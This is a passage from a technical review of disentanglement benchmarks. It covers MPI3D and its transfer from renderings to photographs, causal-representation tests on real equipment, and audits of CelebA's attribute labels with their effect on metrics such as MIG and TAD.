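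Different metrics also still rank models differently on Shapes3D. *From Core to Detail* (2026) tests entropy-ordered flows, a type of model that can convert an image to a code and back exactly. On Shapes3D, every version scored below three VAEs on MIG, yet one version had the highest DCI score of all the models, at 0.52 against 0.42 for β-TCVAE. The paper attributes the reversal to the three hues, because the flow had spread each one evenly over two coordinates. On the FactorVAE metric, which doesn't penalise this, the same version scored 0.80 and the best VAE 0.83. The flow's scores varied by only 0.01 between seeds, but the VAE's varied by 0.15, so its lead of 0.03 could easily be due to chance.

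## MPI3D: photographs with known factors

Of the datasets described so far, only SmallNORB consists of photographs, and it has no computer-generated version, so it can't be used to test whether results on computer-generated images also hold for photographs. Gondal, Wüthrich and colleagues (2019) introduced MPI3D in *On the Transfer of Inductive Bias from Simulation to the Real World* to make that comparison possible.

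The MPI3D photographs show a 3D-printed object fixed to the tip of a robot arm, and their labels are the settings of the apparatus. The arm stood in a closed box, where three cameras at different heights photographed the object. Black sheets kept out stray light, three lamps lit the scene fairly evenly, and a rotating table at the bottom changed the background colour.

| Factor | Values | Factor size | Entropy in bits |
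|---|---|---|---|
| Object colour | white, green, red, blue, brown, olive | 6 | 2.58 |
| Object shape | cone, cube, cylinder, hexagonal prism, pyramid, sphere | 6 | 2.58 |
| Object size | about 45 or 65 mm across | 2 | 1 |
| Camera height | top, centre, bottom | 3 | 1.58 |
| Background colour | purple, sea green, salmon | 3 | 1.58 |
| First joint (turns about a vertical axis) | equal steps over 180° | 40 | 5.32 |
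| Second joint (turns about a horizontal axis) | equal steps over 180° | 40 | 5.32 |

MPI3D is a full grid, so the number of photographs is

$$6 \times 6 \times 2 \times 3 \times 3 \times 40 \times 40 = 1{,}036{,}800$$

(Gondal and colleagues write of four shapes but then list six, and Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for MPI3D-real* also gives six.)

The joint labels avoid two of the problems with orientation in dSprites. Each joint stops after half a turn, so its label never jumps from the highest value back to the lowest. Several of the objects are symmetrical, but their axes of symmetry never line up with the axes of the joints, so turning a joint always changes the picture.

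The "camera height" label records which of three cameras took the picture, so it also captures any difference between their lenses or sensors. Shape is hard to see on the small objects, which make up half the dataset. *Autoencoder for Synthetic to Real Generalization* leaves these objects out because even people can't always tell their shapes apart. The shape label is still correct, but the picture may not contain the information, as with the square in dSprites.

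### The same scene three times

Gondal and colleagues also rendered the whole grid twice, using the design files from which they had built the platform. MPI3D-toy is deliberately simple. MPI3D-realistic looks so much like the photographs that Gondal and colleagues point to details such as a crack in the floor to tell the two apart. Most studies shrink the photographs and the realistic renderings to 64×64 pixels, the original size of the toy images, which hides some of those details.

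Every combination of factor values in MPI3D has a simple rendering, a realistic rendering and a photograph, all with the same labels. A researcher can therefore change the source of the images while keeping the factors and their values the same. Moving from dSprites to Shapes3D, by contrast, changes the factors, the number of values each one takes and the style of the images at once, so any of these changes could cause a drop in the score.

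A result reported on "MPI3D" may come from rendered images rather than photographs. The 14,000-model comparison used the photographs, but *Disentangled Representation Learning via Flow Matching* and *Steering Training Trajectories in Diffusion Representation Learning* (2026) both used MPI3D-toy. A fourth version contains photographs of more complex objects. Hugging Face lists only four colours and four shapes for it, which gives 460,800 images. *Disentanglement with Holographic Reduced Representations* (2026) reports results on "MPI3D-C", presumably this version. Scores on the fourth version aren't directly comparable with scores on the others, because two factors have different numbers of values.

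### Moving the encoder, or only the settings

For their own experiments, Gondal and colleagues trained 270 models: six methods with five settings and three seeds each, on each of the three versions. They then took encoders trained on renderings and scored them on the photographs. All the methods did much worse than when they trained on the photographs themselves. The results appear only as plots, but *Weakly Supervised Disentangled Generative Causal Representation Learning* (2020) gives figures for a similar test. It compares its own method, DEAR, with a TCVAE on the FactorVAE metric:

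| Trained on | Scored on | DEAR | TCVAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic renderings | Realistic renderings | 0.95 | 0.58 |
| Photographs | Photographs | 0.96 | 0.58 |
| Realistic renderings | Photographs | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Photographs | Realistic renderings | 0.56 | 0.34 |

With seven factors, guessing scores 0.14. When encoders trained on renderings were tested on photographs, DEAR lost more than half of its lead over guessing and the TCVAE lost exactly half. Both methods did as well on photographs as on renderings when they trained on photographs, so the photographs were not inherently harder. Scores also fell when encoders trained on photographs were tested on renderings. The encoders seem to depend on fine properties of their training images, even when a person can barely see the difference.

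The losses were uneven across factors. When Gondal and colleagues gave photographs to a FactorVAE trained on the realistic renderings, its reconstructions nearly always had the right background colour, arm position and camera height, but often the wrong object. They suggest this is because VAEs concentrate on whatever changes the most pixels, and a small object changes few. A FactorVAE trained on the toy version failed completely on the photographs.

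The autoencoder study measured how much the realism of the renderings matters, using only the large objects. It gave each model a photograph and compared the output with the rendering of the same combination of factors, on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. An ordinary VAE scored 0.50 after training on the toy version and 0.74 after training on the realistic one. Realism mattered much less for an autoencoder built on a network already trained on ordinary photographs of other subjects, which scored about 0.90 and 0.92 respectively. These scores measure how accurately a model reproduces the image, which it can do even with an entangled code.

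Gondal and colleagues also tried transferring only the choice of method and setting. They picked the combination that scored best on renderings, trained it from scratch on photographs, and compared it with a randomly chosen model. It scored higher than the random model 72% of the time when they picked it using the realistic renderings, and 78% when they used the toy renderings. They chose the metric at random both for picking and for judging, so the closest figure from the 14,000-model comparison is 52.7%, for changing both dataset and metric. Settings transfer far better between two versions of one scene than between unrelated datasets.

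The toy version's apparent advantage surprised the researchers. It may be chance, since each setting had only three seeds, but there is no sign that choosing settings requires a realistic rendering. Training an encoder does seem to require one. Using either rendering means first building a labelled simulation of the scene, which is only practical if its factors are already known.

### What is still artificial

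MPI3D was recorded with real cameras, but in other ways it resembles dSprites. All seven factors are independent, the arm never touches anything, and there is only one scene. Each combination of factors has only one photograph, so the dataset can't show how much two pictures with identical labels differ. Locatello and colleagues class the images as a deterministic function of the factors. This is true of the stored file, but a camera can produce different images from the same factor values.

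The factors have very different numbers of values, with two for size and forty for each joint. Each bit of information therefore adds 0.143 to the MIG score if it is about size, but only 0.027 if it is about a joint. A representation that perfectly separated the camera, the background and the two joints would have a MIG of 4/7, or 0.57, without recording anything about the object. This case is plausible, because Gondal and colleagues found that their best models partly separated those four factors and size, but did poorly on some shapes and colours.

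### A finger that can hit the cube

*On the Transfer of Disentangled Representations in Realistic Settings* (Dittadi, Träuble et al., 2020) uses a dataset without the full grid of factor combinations. The scene shows a robot finger with three joints that can push a cube around a bowl-shaped stage. The seven factors are the three joint angles, the cube's position along two axes, its rotation and its hue. Five of these have 30 values, rotation has 10 and hue has 12, which makes about 2.9 billion combinations. Only about 1.5 billion are possible, because in the others the finger would pass through the cube or the floor, so the finger's possible positions depend on where the cube is.

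The dataset contains one million simulated images, less than 0.1% of the possible combinations, plus 1,809 photographs of the real robot. The simulated images are labeled with their simulator settings, and the photographs with recorded values for the same seven factors. Rotation runs from 0° to 81° in steps of 9°, so every picture has one rotation label. However, these labels still represent a circular factor as a line, as with dSprites squares limited to a quarter turn.

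Dittadi and colleagues point out that the β-VAE score and the FactorVAE metric, which hold one factor fixed, are hard to compute when the grid of factor combinations is incomplete. SAP and modularity didn't identify the models that looked disentangled, but MIG and DCI disentanglement did.

None of the models with the usual small architecture from the 14,000-model comparison captured all seven factors well, so Dittadi and colleagues designed a much deeper one and trained 1,080 β-VAEs with it. Half of the models trained on pairs of images that differed in exactly one factor. Of that half, 29% had a DCI disentanglement above 0.99, while the models trained without such pairs learned entangled representations. Some of the best models also generated combinations that can't occur, with the fingertip passing straight through the cube in their traversals.

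The next step was to test what the high scores were worth:

1. Train a predictor to read the factors other than hue from a model's representation of simulated images.
2. Test it on images with cube colours that the predictor has not seen but the encoder has.
3. Test it on simulated images with colours that are new to the encoder as well.
4. Test it on the photographs, without any further training.

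In step 2, models with higher disentanglement scores gave clearly smaller errors, at least when the predictor was a set of boosted decision trees. The link was weaker in step 3 and "minor at best" in step 4. Adding random noise to the training images helped much more with the photographs than disentanglement did. With noise added, the predictors located the cube to within 5% of its range on each axis, on average. A nearly perfect score on the simulation was therefore little help in identifying which encoder would work on photographs.

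### Five knobs on a light tunnel

Dependent factors are the main subject of causal representation learning, a neighbouring field that tries to recover both the factors behind the data and how they influence one another. Its methods come with proofs that they find the right factors under stated assumptions. *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (Gamella, Bing and Runge, 2025) tests three of these methods on a piece of laboratory equipment.

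The equipment is a tunnel with a coloured lamp at one end, a camera, light sensors, and two rotating polarizers, which are filters that dim the light depending on the angle between them. The labels are the five control inputs: the brightness of the red, green and blue lights and the two polarizer angles $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$. The light that reaches the camera is proportional to

$$\cos^2(\theta_1-\theta_2) + \beta_0$$

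where $\beta_0$ is a small constant for light that the polarizers never block. Turning both polarizers together leaves this value unchanged, so overall brightness reveals only the difference between the angles. The separate angles show up in a halo of reflections at the edge of the picture. A network trained with the labels could recover all five inputs, so the information is there.

The researchers set the inputs according to rules that satisfied each method's assumptions. They also built a noise-free simulator of the tunnel and ran every method on its output.

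- Contrastive CRL learns from batches of data in which the experimenter has shifted one input at a time. Its mean correlation coefficient (MCC), the same average of absolute correlations that served to score DSReg, was 0.89 on simulated images and 0.29 on real ones.
- The multiview method compares different measurements of the same moment and should extract what they share. It recovered the colours from the camera and the light sensors. It failed to find a polarizer angle shared by the camera and an angle sensor, although the sensor reading was almost exactly the angle itself. Results on simulated data were about the same.
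- CITRIS learns from sequences in which it knows which input the experimenter changed at each step. It failed on both kinds of data. The average $R^2$ between each factor and the latents meant for it was 0.09 on real data and 0.12 on simulated data.

Only the first of these results suggests that the camera is the cause. The simulated images look very similar to the real ones, but the real lamp flickers 2,000 times a second and the sensors add noise that varies with the polarizer angles. The method's proof can allow for simple added noise, but its implementation assumes none. The other two methods failed even without noise, so something else must be at least partly responsible, perhaps the training. Gamella and colleagues could not identify the cause, even after reproducing the original synthetic experiments and searching widely for better settings.

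According to the researchers, a method that fails on such a simple device will probably fail on harder ones, but a method that passes might still fail elsewhere. The test also can't show whether the methods' assumptions about causes hold in nature, because the researchers chose how the five inputs depend on each other.

### Realistic pictures without a camera

Improving the simulation can also make the test harder. *CausalVerse* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2025) offers 24 simulated scenes of people in rooms, simple physics, robots and traffic. The labels are the simulator's own variables, from 3 to more than 100 per scene, and many of them depend on others through physical laws. The dataset has about 200,000 images, plus videos totalling 3 million frames according to the abstract or 300 million according to the main text.

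The main comparison used three physics scenes. $R^2$ here measures how well all the latent dimensions together predict a block of factors, and MCC measures whether single dimensions match single factors.

| Method | MCC | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the labels | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Sufficient Change | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Contrastive Learning | 0.43 | 0.97 |
| Multiview | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| Mechanism Sparsity | 0.26 | 0.32 |

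Contrastive Learning captured nearly everything about the factors but mixed them thoroughly. Neither it nor the multiview method is guaranteed to separate individual factors, so the mixing is less of a failure than it looks. Sufficient Change is guaranteed to separate them, but only if the data come from enough different conditions, and these scenes had only four views. Its MCC clearly improved when Chen, Deng and colleagues generated a version of one scene with enough views. They also tested five other methods on two video scenes, and no MCC exceeded 0.26.

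The *CausalVerse* images have no sensor noise, so camera effects can't explain the low scores. The number of factors and the links between them also changed, so greater realism is not the only new difficulty. Unlike MPI3D, *CausalVerse* has no matching photographs, so it can't show how its scores would change on real camera images.

### From flat shapes to household objects

In *Transferring disentangled representations*, Dapueto, Noceti and Odone (2024) made the most direct attempt to transfer a representation from drawings to photographs. They trained VAEs on drawn datasets, using pairs of images that differed in one factor, and then applied the encoders to other datasets. One of these, Coil100, contains photographs of 100 objects on a motorized turntable, to which they added rotated and rescaled copies. Another, RGB-D Objects, contains video frames of household objects with cluttered backgrounds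 and lighting that the labels don't cover.

| Trained on | Applied to | DCI disentanglement | MIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Color-dSprites | 0.43 | 0.34 |
| dSprites | Noisy-dSprites | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Color-dSprites | Coil100 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Color-dSprites | RGB-D Objects | 0.08 | 0.02 |

Much of the drop occurs even without photographs. With background noise behind the same white shapes, DCI disentanglement was half its value on Color-dSprites, and accuracy for horizontal position was 18% instead of 76%. For the photographs, part of the drop comes from factors absent from the drawings. The turntable angle in Coil100 is a rotation in depth, and the encoder trained on flat shapes predicted it at chance level.

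The encoders still held information about the object after the move, but mostly no longer separated it into single dimensions. On RGB-D Objects, a classifier using the whole representation named the object's category correctly 86% of the time. The researchers kept only one object per category, so the classifier had to recognize the same mug again, not mugs in general. With only the single most relevant latent dimension, accuracy fell to 37%. Further training on the photographs, without labels, raised accuracy with the whole representation to 89% but lowered DCI disentanglement to about 0.06.

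A high score on rendered images is therefore weak evidence that the same encoder will be disentangled on photographs, even when the factors are the same and the renderings look realistic. It is better evidence about the training recipe, provided the renderings show the same scene. Measuring how disentangled an encoder is on photographs still requires labeled photographs. MPI3D has labels because a machine set every factor, which is impossible for most of the photographs people would want to use.

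## CelebA: human labels in place of generating factors

People have to label ordinary photographs after they are taken, because nobody sets the factors beforehand. CelebA, introduced in *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2014), is the usual example in disentanglement research. It contains 202,599 photographs of 10,177 people. Each photograph comes with the person's identity, the positions of five facial landmarks, and 40 yes-or-no attribute labels, about 8.1 million in all.

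Liu, Luo and colleagues built CelebA to train networks that predict attributes, and their own network matched the labels 87% of the time. Their only account of where the labels came from is that a professional labelling company annotated each image. Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022), in *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, point out that this account includes no procedure and no estimate of how accurate or consistent the labels are.

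### Forty questions about a face

The attributes include eyeglasses, bangs, blond hair, smiling, male, young, oval face, pointy nose and attractive. None of them covers head angle, lighting or background, although these can change far more pixels than a pair of glasses. Encoding head angle in its own latent dimension therefore does not raise a model's score, just as tracking the added colour does not in Color-dSprites.

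Many of the attributes are matters of degree. Smiles range from faint to broad, and hairlines recede gradually, but someone at the labelling company had to label each one yes or no, and nobody outside the company knows what threshold they used. "Attractive" is a matter of taste, and "Blurry" describes the photograph rather than the person.

The attributes also depend on each other. Few men wear lipstick or heavy make-up, and a face with a goatee can't truthfully have the label "no beard". Do and Tran write that such links make it very difficult to match independent latent dimensions to several attributes at once. They suggest isolating the factors and learning one at a time. (Experiments with deliberately correlated factors are the subject of a later section.)

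Forty yes-or-no attributes have $2^{40}$ combinations, or about 1.1 trillion, so CelebA could never be a full grid. This rules out a fair use of the FactorVAE metric, which holds one factor fixed and varies the others. A batch of 64 men shares much more than the label "male". A batch of 64 people who aren't bald is practically a random sample, because hardly anyone in CelebA is bald.

### How often people agree about a face

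In the first of three checks on the labels, Wu and colleagues had two annotators independently label all 40 attributes for 1,000 randomly chosen CelebA photographs, cropped to the face. The annotators agreed at least 95% of the time on only 12 attributes.

| Attribute | Disagreements in 1,000 photographs |
|---|---|
| Eyeglasses | 3 |
| Wearing a hat | 14 |
| Mouth slightly open | 17 |
| Bald | 18 |
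| Male | 23 |
| Smiling | 141 |
| Young | 169 |
| Attractive | 377 |
| Oval face | 466 |
| Pointy nose | 490 |
| High cheekbones | 512 |

For the last three, the annotators agreed about as often as they would have by chance. Clearer definitions would settle some of the other disagreements. All three about eyeglasses, for example, involved glasses that the person had pushed up onto their head.

Agreement of 95% means less for a rare attribute than for a common one. Only about 3% of the faces are labeled "bald", and two annotators who each picked a random 3% of faces as bald would still agree on 94% of them. The 18 disagreements about baldness are therefore many compared with the roughly 30 bald people expected among 1,000.

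The second check used CelebA's own labels. The dataset includes many photographs twice, with different cropping or brightness. Wu and colleagues used a face-recognition network to find very similar pairs of the same person, then removed by hand the pairs that weren't duplicates. The two images in each of the remaining 5,068 pairs show the same face at the same moment, so their labels should be identical. Every attribute had contradictory labels in some pairs, from 10 pairs for eyeglasses to 860 for pointy nose.

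To account for some attributes being rarer than others, they divided each count by the number of contradictions expected from random labelling with the same share of yes answers. The ratio was 0.005 for male, 0.08 for bald and 0.42 for pointy nose, where 1 means no better than random.

The value for "high cheekbones" was only 0.14, although the two annotators had disagreed about them half the time. The company's workers apparently followed a fairly stable rule that the two annotators, looking at the same faces, did not share. A model could learn that rule and score well on "high cheekbones" even if its dimension does not encode what the name suggests.

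Liu and Guo (2018), in *Attributes in Multiple Facial Images*, compared different photographs of each of the 1,000 people in CelebA's test set and found that labels for lasting traits, such as a pointy nose or an oval face, changed from one photograph to another. Some of these changes may occur because CelebA occasionally files two people under one identity. Varkarakis and Corcoran cleaned the identities in 2020 and kept 197,477 photographs of 9,996 people.

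### The wrong answers are mostly on one side

For the third check, Wu and colleagues looked for outright errors in the 12 attributes on which annotators could agree. For each attribute, they drew at least 500 photographs labelled yes and at least 500 labelled no. Two people judged each photograph independently, then discussed their disagreements until they reached a decision.

Error rates varied widely between labels. Of the faces labelled bald, 43% were not bald, while only 0.4% of those labelled not bald were bald. Of the faces labelled as having a beard (marked "no" for "no beard"), 39% had none, while only 1% of those labelled "no beard" had one. The highest error rates were 57% for faces labelled as having a goatee and 56% for those labelled as wearing a necklace.

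Some of these errors come from cropping. Wu and colleagues judged only what was visible in the cropped face, and the company may have seen a necklace further down in the full picture. Such labels are still a problem for disentanglement researchers, who usually crop the photographs too, because a model can't learn about a necklace outside the frame. The errors for goatees and beards are more likely to come from stubble, which people classify differently.

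*MAAD-Face* (Terhörst, Fährmann and colleagues, 2020) had already reported a smaller check of all 40 attributes. For each attribute, three evaluators looked at 50 photographs labelled yes and 50 labelled no, and 85% of these CelebA labels matched their judgement. Agreement was 100% for "male" and "wearing a hat", 75% for "young" and 62% for "oval face". Terhörst and colleagues warn that these figures are only indications, because the samples are small and the judgements reflect the opinions of three people.

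The share of correct labels in CelebA as a whole is probably higher than 85%. Half of each sample had the label yes, but most attributes are uncommon in the dataset, and the labels for people who lack them are usually right. For baldness, the evaluators agreed with 84% of the labels in the balanced sample. In the full dataset, the same error rates would make about 99% of the labels correct.

The two audits give conflicting results for some attributes. Terhörst and colleagues' evaluators rejected 3 of 50 goatee labels, while Wu and colleagues' rejected 287 of 500, a difference too large to be explained by chance. "Error" here means disagreement with a particular set of judges, and CelebA's images didn't come from a rendering program or robot rig whose settings could show who is right.

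### A perfect dimension and an imperfect label

Label errors put a limit on the scores, and for "mouth slightly open" one can work it out. The label is yes for 97,942 photographs, or 48.3%. By Wu and colleagues' estimate, 1.6% of these yes labels are wrong and 20.9% of the no labels are. (Their abstract gives the two rates the other way round, but their table and main text agree on this order.)

Suppose one latent dimension records perfectly whether each person's mouth is really open. The share of people with open mouths is then

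$$0.483 \times 0.984 + 0.517 \times 0.209 \approx 0.583$$

which gives the dimension an entropy of 0.980 bits. Among photographs labelled open, 1.6% are closed, which leaves 0.118 bits of uncertainty about the real mouth. Among those labelled closed, 20.9% are open, which leaves 0.739 bits. The mutual information between the mouth and its label is therefore

$$0.980 - (0.483 \times 0.118 + 0.517 \times 0.739) \approx 0.54 \text{ bits}$$

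The label's entropy is almost exactly 1 bit, so the perfect dimension can contribute at most 0.54 to the MIG instead of 1. Terhörst and colleagues' evaluators found the opposite imbalance in errors, with 12% of the yes labels wrong and 8% of the no labels, but their rates give almost the same ceiling, 0.53.

Repeating the calculation for other attributes with Wu and colleagues' error rates shows how much rarity matters. The shares for male, eyeglasses and goatee follow from entropies that Do and Tran published, and the share for bald comes from the duplicate photographs.

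| Attribute | Labelled yes | Entropy in bits | Wrong among yes | Wrong among no | Correct overall | Ceiling for a perfect dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouth slightly open | 48% | 1.00 | 1.6% | 20.9% | 88% | 0.54 |
| Male | 42% | 0.98 | 4.2% | 0.2% | 98% | 0.87 |
| Eyeglasses | 6% | 0.35 | 3.0% | 0.4% | 99% | 0.88 |
| Goatee | 6% | 0.34 | 57.4% | 1.0% | 95% | 0.26 |
| Bald | 3% | 0.19 | 43.4% | 0.4% | 98% | 0.41 |

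The labels for male and bald are both about 98% correct, but the ceiling for bald is less than half as high. Few people in the dataset are bald, so the label has only 0.19 bits of entropy, and a few thousand wrong labels remove most of that information. Because MIG divides by entropy, 0.1 bits of information about baldness also raises the score five times as much as 0.1 bits about an evenly split attribute such as smiling.

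These ceilings apply to a dimension that records only yes or no. A dimension that measured how far apart the lips are might do better, because the wrong labels probably belong mostly to mouths that are barely open. If the only difference was that the company required a wider gap than Wu and colleagues did, such a dimension could predict the label perfectly.

The errors seem to follow a pattern. Wu and colleagues trained classifiers on the original labels, and the best one predicted those of new photographs with 94.2% accuracy. An error rate of 5.8% leaves at most 0.32 bits of uncertainty about a two-valued label, so the photographs contain at least 0.68 bits of information about the company's answer, more than the 0.54 bits that the true state of the mouth provides.

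The researchers also corrected the labels for the whole dataset. They labelled the test set by hand, trained several classifiers on parts of it, and used these to sort the remaining photographs. They accepted the classifiers' labels where the classifiers agreed and a spot check found few errors. They labelled many of the other photographs themselves, and in total checked 30% of CelebA by hand. The share of photographs labelled as showing an open mouth rose from 48.3% to 63.4%. This is more than the 58% expected from the error rates they had measured, so the original labels may be even worse than the audit suggested.

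Classifiers trained and tested on the corrected labels reached 95.5% accuracy, but any mixture of original and corrected labels lowered accuracy to 85–87%. Wu and colleagues also mapped which parts of the photographs influenced one type of classifier. It relied on the mouth with the corrected labels but showed no clear focus there with the original ones. A representation can therefore score higher on "mouth slightly open" by tracking whatever the labellers responded to than by tracking the mouth.

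### Gaps close to zero

Label errors are still not the main reason models score badly on CelebA. Do and Tran trained three kinds of model, each with 65 latent dimensions, and computed RMIG, their version of the mutual information gap, for individual attributes. AAE, the third model in the table, is an autoencoder that matches its overall distribution of codes to a Gaussian without adding noise to each code.

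| Model | Bangs | Smiling | Black hair | Eyeglasses | Goatee | Male |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactorVAE | 0.174 | 0.096 | 0.043 | 0.041 | 0.034 | 0.006 |
| β-VAE | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.022 | 0.005 | 0.033 | 0.009 |
| AAE | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.028 | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.006 |

These scores are all far below the ceilings that label errors impose. Male has one of the most reliable labels in CelebA and the lowest FactorVAE score in the table. One likely reason is that many visible properties differ between the men and the women in these photographs. If one dimension tracks hair length and another tracks make-up, both predict fairly well whether the person is a man, so the gap between them is small even though the model may have separated hair from make-up correctly.

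A gap near zero could also mean that no single dimension has much information about the attribute. The gap alone doesn't distinguish the two cases, but publishing the highest mutual information beside it would. The models' relative scores agree with the traversals, in which Do and Tran saw the FactorVAE's dimensions match the attributes better than those of the other two models.

Do and Tran also proposed scores that need no labels. Their WSEPIN measures, for each latent dimension, how much information it holds about the image that the other dimensions don't:

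$$I(x; z_i \mid z_{\neq i}) = I(x; z) - I(x; z_{\neq i})$$

WSEPIN then averages over dimensions, giving more weight to informative ones so that unused dimensions don't lower the result. It doesn't need the labelling company's labels, but it has two drawbacks. In Do and Tran's comparison of β-VAEs and FactorVAEs, the models with the highest WSEPIN were β-VAEs whose dimensions often failed to match the known factors, and they conclude that a proper evaluation should use ground-truth factors. The estimate also became unstable in a dSprites test with 15 or 20 latent dimensions, fewer than models of faces usually have, and some of the information values came out negative, which is impossible.

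### TAD, a score made for yes-or-no attributes

Yeats, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *NashAE*, designed a score specifically for data like CelebA, called the Total AUROC Difference or TAD. AUROC measures how well a number separates two groups. It is the probability that a random photograph with the attribute has a higher value than a random photograph without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The steps are:

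1. For each attribute, calculate what proportion of its entropy disappears when one other attribute is known. If any other attribute removes more than 0.2 of it, drop the attribute.
2. Encode several thousand photographs and calculate the AUROC of every latent dimension for every remaining attribute. Count a dimension that falls when the attribute is present as equally good.
3. Keep only the attributes for which some dimension reaches 0.75. These count as captured.
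4. For each captured attribute, subtract the second-highest AUROC from the highest, and add up the differences.

The first step removes "male", "wearing lipstick" and "wearing earrings", among others. It can remove one attribute in a pair and keep the other. Suppose only men have goatees. Knowing whether a person is a man then removes about 25% of the entropy of "goatee", which is enough to drop it. Knowing whether the person has a goatee removes only about 9% of the entropy of "male", so this comparison would keep "male", which is dropped because of some other attribute.

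The rule deals with correlation but ignores label quality, so it discards "male", whose labels are unusually good, and has no safeguard against poorly labelled attributes such as "pointy nose". It also discards the attributes that would show whether a model can separate things that usually occur together.

AUROC is much less affected by an attribute's rarity than mutual information is. Yeats and colleagues ran a test on artificial data in which one dimension was informative about an attribute and the other was unrelated to it. TAD was 0.417, and it was 0.412 when one answer was 50 times as common as the other. When the second dimension was also strongly correlated with the attribute, TAD fell to about 0.04, as it should.

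Label errors can still push a dimension that captures an attribute perfectly below TAD's AUROC cut-off of 0.75. Given Wu and colleagues' error rates, a dimension that perfectly recorded whether a necklace is visible would have an AUROC of only 0.69, so TAD would count the necklace attribute as not learned. A perfect dimension for baldness would just pass, at 0.78.

NashAE is an autoencoder without added noise. During training, small networks learn to predict each latent dimension from all the others, while the encoder learns to make their predictions useless. The parameter λ sets the weight of this goal in the encoder's training, and λ = 0 gives a plain autoencoder. Yeats and colleagues compared NashAE with three VAE variants on CelebA, using 32 latent dimensions and three training runs per setting. The table shows results for each method's best setting and for the plain autoencoder. The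 last column divides the average TAD by the average number of captured attributes.

| Model | TAD | Attributes captured | TAD per captured attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| NashAE, λ = 0.2 | 0.543 | 5.0 | 0.11 |
| β-TCVAE, β = 15 | 0.446 | 4.3 | 0.10 |
| β-VAE, β = 100 | 0.351 | 2.3 | 0.15 |
| FactorVAE, β = 15 | 0.285 | 3.0 | 0.10 |
| Plain autoencoder | 0.235 | 5.3 | 0.04 |

NashAE has the highest TAD, but the β-VAE has the largest average gap. TAD is the sum of the gaps, so a model can raise it by separating attributes more clearly or by capturing more of them. NashAE's lead over the β-VAE comes from capturing twice as many. Yeats and colleagues reasonably present this as an advantage of their method, but capturing more attributes is not the same as being more disentangled. The gaps are also small for every model. A perfect dimension with an uninformative runner-up would have a gap of 0.5,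 and even the β-VAE averages less than a third of that. The best models captured about five of CelebA's 40 attributes.

Like MIG and SAP, TAD evaluates each attribute separately, so it would not penalize a representation if one dimension were the best detector of both bangs and blond hair.

### Traversals chosen by eye

Most disentanglement papers that use CelebA don't calculate a score on it. They measure disentanglement on dSprites or a similar dataset and then show latent traversals of faces. *IB-GAN* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2025) follows this pattern with a model first presented in 2021. The model is a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator learns to make images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. On dSprites, it scored 0.80 on the FactorVAE metric, about the same as FactorVAE's 0.81. For CelebA, the paper shows rows of faces in which the angle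 of the head, the gender or the skin tone changes.

These rows provide evidence that attribute scores can't. CelebA has no label for head angle, so a traversal may be the only sign that a model has isolated it. But somebody chose which dimensions to show, which face to start from and what to call the change. A reader who sees three good rows doesn't know what the other dimensions do.

The name given to a row can also cover a mixture of properties. When a face changes from a man's to a woman's, the hair, make-up and jaw usually change together. The dimension may be tracking gender as a single property or mixing several properties that a better model would separate, and the picture looks the same either way. A later section describes user studies on whether people can use such dimensions in practice.

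Jeon and colleagues report one metric for CelebA, the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the overall statistics of generated and real images. Lower scores are better, and IB-GAN scored 7.4, an ordinary GAN 8.4 and a β-VAE 131.0. FID measures how realistic and varied the faces are, not disentanglement. The ordinary GAN came close to IB-GAN on FID although its FactorVAE score on dSprites was only 0.40.

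Yeats and colleagues picked the rows less arbitrarily. For bangs, blond hair and male, they used the labels to find the latent dimension with the highest AUROC, then varied it across the range it takes on 1,000 random photographs. In the models trained for disentanglement, the faces changed as the attribute's name suggested. In the plain autoencoder and the ordinary VAE, a dimension could have a high AUROC even though varying it changed almost nothing or produced odd distortions.

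They suspect that several dimensions in those models share the same information, so changing one alone gives the decoder a combination it has never seen. Their measurements support this, since the helper networks could predict a dimension from the others with an average $R^2$ of 0.52 in the plain autoencoder, against 0.04 in NashAE with λ = 0.2. A label-based score shows what a dimension reveals about a photograph, but it takes a traversal to show what the decoder does when that dimension changes.

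### Why researchers use it anyway

The best argument for CelebA is that it can test whether a method works on ordinary photographs, which the alternatives can't. A method that works only when every factor is independent, labelled and evenly spread would be of little use on such images. Do and Tran make applicability to real datasets one of their requirements for a good metric, and they object to DCI because it makes sense only when the labels cover everything that varies in the images. A partial list of attributes can still show whether a model has a dimension for smiling, even if it can't show whether that dimension also responds to the lighting.

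Random label errors lower every model's score, because all models are scored against the same labels, so comparisons between models might still be valid even if the absolute scores mean little. This argument is less convincing for the mouth labels, because their errors follow a pattern, and a model that happens to pick up the labellers' habits would gain an unfair advantage.

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by choosing attributes carefully. The labels for eyeglasses are good, and Wu and colleagues have released their corrected labels for open mouths. Separate scores for a few such attributes would be more informative than an average over all 40, which include pointy noses and attractiveness.

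Researchers could also use other labels, such as those in MAAD-Face, which has 3.3 million photographs and 47 attributes. Terhörst and colleagues built it without asking anyone to label the photographs. They trained classifiers on CelebA and a smaller dataset, Labeled Faces in the Wild, then applied them to a third collection of faces. Each classifier made 100 predictions per photograph, with different parts of the network switched off each time. If the predictions were uncertain or varied too much, the program left the label blank, as it did for about 20% of labels.

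The same three evaluators agreed with 91% of the MAAD-Face labels, compared with 85% for CelebA. Agreement on "young" rose from 75% to 99%, and on "attractive" from 81% to 100%. The classifier can be more accurate than the labels it learned from because it assigns a label only when its confidence is high. This makes the labels less suitable for testing disentanglement than the 91% suggests, because leaving out the doubtful faces removes the middle of the range, where a latent dimension would perform worst. Terhörst and colleagues also warn that the remaining labels may be correlated with whatever conditions make the classifier confident.

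### Asking a vision-language model

Barami, Berman and colleagues (2025), in *Disentanglement Beyond Static vs. Dynamic*, propose to automate the whole process, including the choice of factors. Their benchmark covers video, audio and other sequences. For video, they use a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and answers in text:

1. Show the model pairs of samples and ask it to describe the differences.
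2. Have a language model group the answers into factors, such as hair colour or lighting, and discard the rare ones.
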